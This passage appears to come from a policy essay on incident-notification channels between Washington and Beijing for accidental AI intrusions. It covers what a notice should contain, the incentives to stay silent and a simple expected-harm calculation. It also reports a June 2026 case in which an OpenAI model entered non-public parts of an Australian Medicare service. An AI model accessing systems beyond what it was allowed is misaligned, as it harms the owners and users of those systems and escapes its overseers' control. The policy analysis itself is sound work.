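The first four fields are enough for a Chinese company to find the package and remove it. Washington could send them immediately and decide later whether to add the model's name. Deciding how much to share about the method takes more judgement. Defenders sometimes need to know how an intruder got in, but a description of the flaw is usually enough, and the sender can leave out how the model discovered it.

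The notice should also state that the action was unintended. Beijing would care most about this claim and have the most trouble checking it, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. An early notice that includes a package name the recipient can check is decent evidence of an accident, because a spy agency would rarely reveal its own intrusion before the victim had found it. A notice that arrives after the victim has complained is much weaker evidence.

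### Reasons to stay silent

A government may still prefer not to report an incident, because doing so means admitting a failure and giving its rival material for propaganda. Reporting could also cause commercial harm. Bessent has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Beijing would have to consider that Washington might use a report about a Chinese model to justify them. American companies may worry about lawsuits.

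Suppose, using invented numbers, that sending a full notice does a government 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. If it stays silent and the rival discovers the intrusion, the resulting suspicion does it 20 units of harm. The government is better off sending the notice if the chance of discovery is above 10%, because 0.10 × 20 = 2. At a 5% chance, it is better off staying silent. If leaving out the model and method cut the harm from the notice to 0.5 units, the government would be better off sending it whenever the chance of discovery was above 2.5%, including at 5%.

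The example assumes the rival believes the notice. If notices removed only half the suspicion, the two thresholds would double, to 20% and 5%. A short form therefore helps most when the two sides have built some credibility through routine use.

Other rules could further reduce the risk of sending a notice. The governments could agree to keep notices confidential for a fixed period and not to cite them as grounds for sanctions. The second promise would be hard to police, because Washington could find the same facts elsewhere and act on those. Neither rule would penalise a government that sent nothing. The voluntary declaration system under the Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness, and it has continued for a long time despite missing and false declarations.

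Sometimes a government will stay silent about an incident because it doesn't know it happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government heard about the intrusion only in September. Since Australia is an American ally, China could hardly expect to hear about a similar incident sooner.

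Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries have weak domestic systems for reporting incidents, but they would set up the channel anyway because it will take time to build and costs little. That seems right, but the domestic systems need to catch up quickly. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state government. A warning based on such a report could reach Beijing long after a Chinese security team had found the intrusion and drawn its own conclusions.
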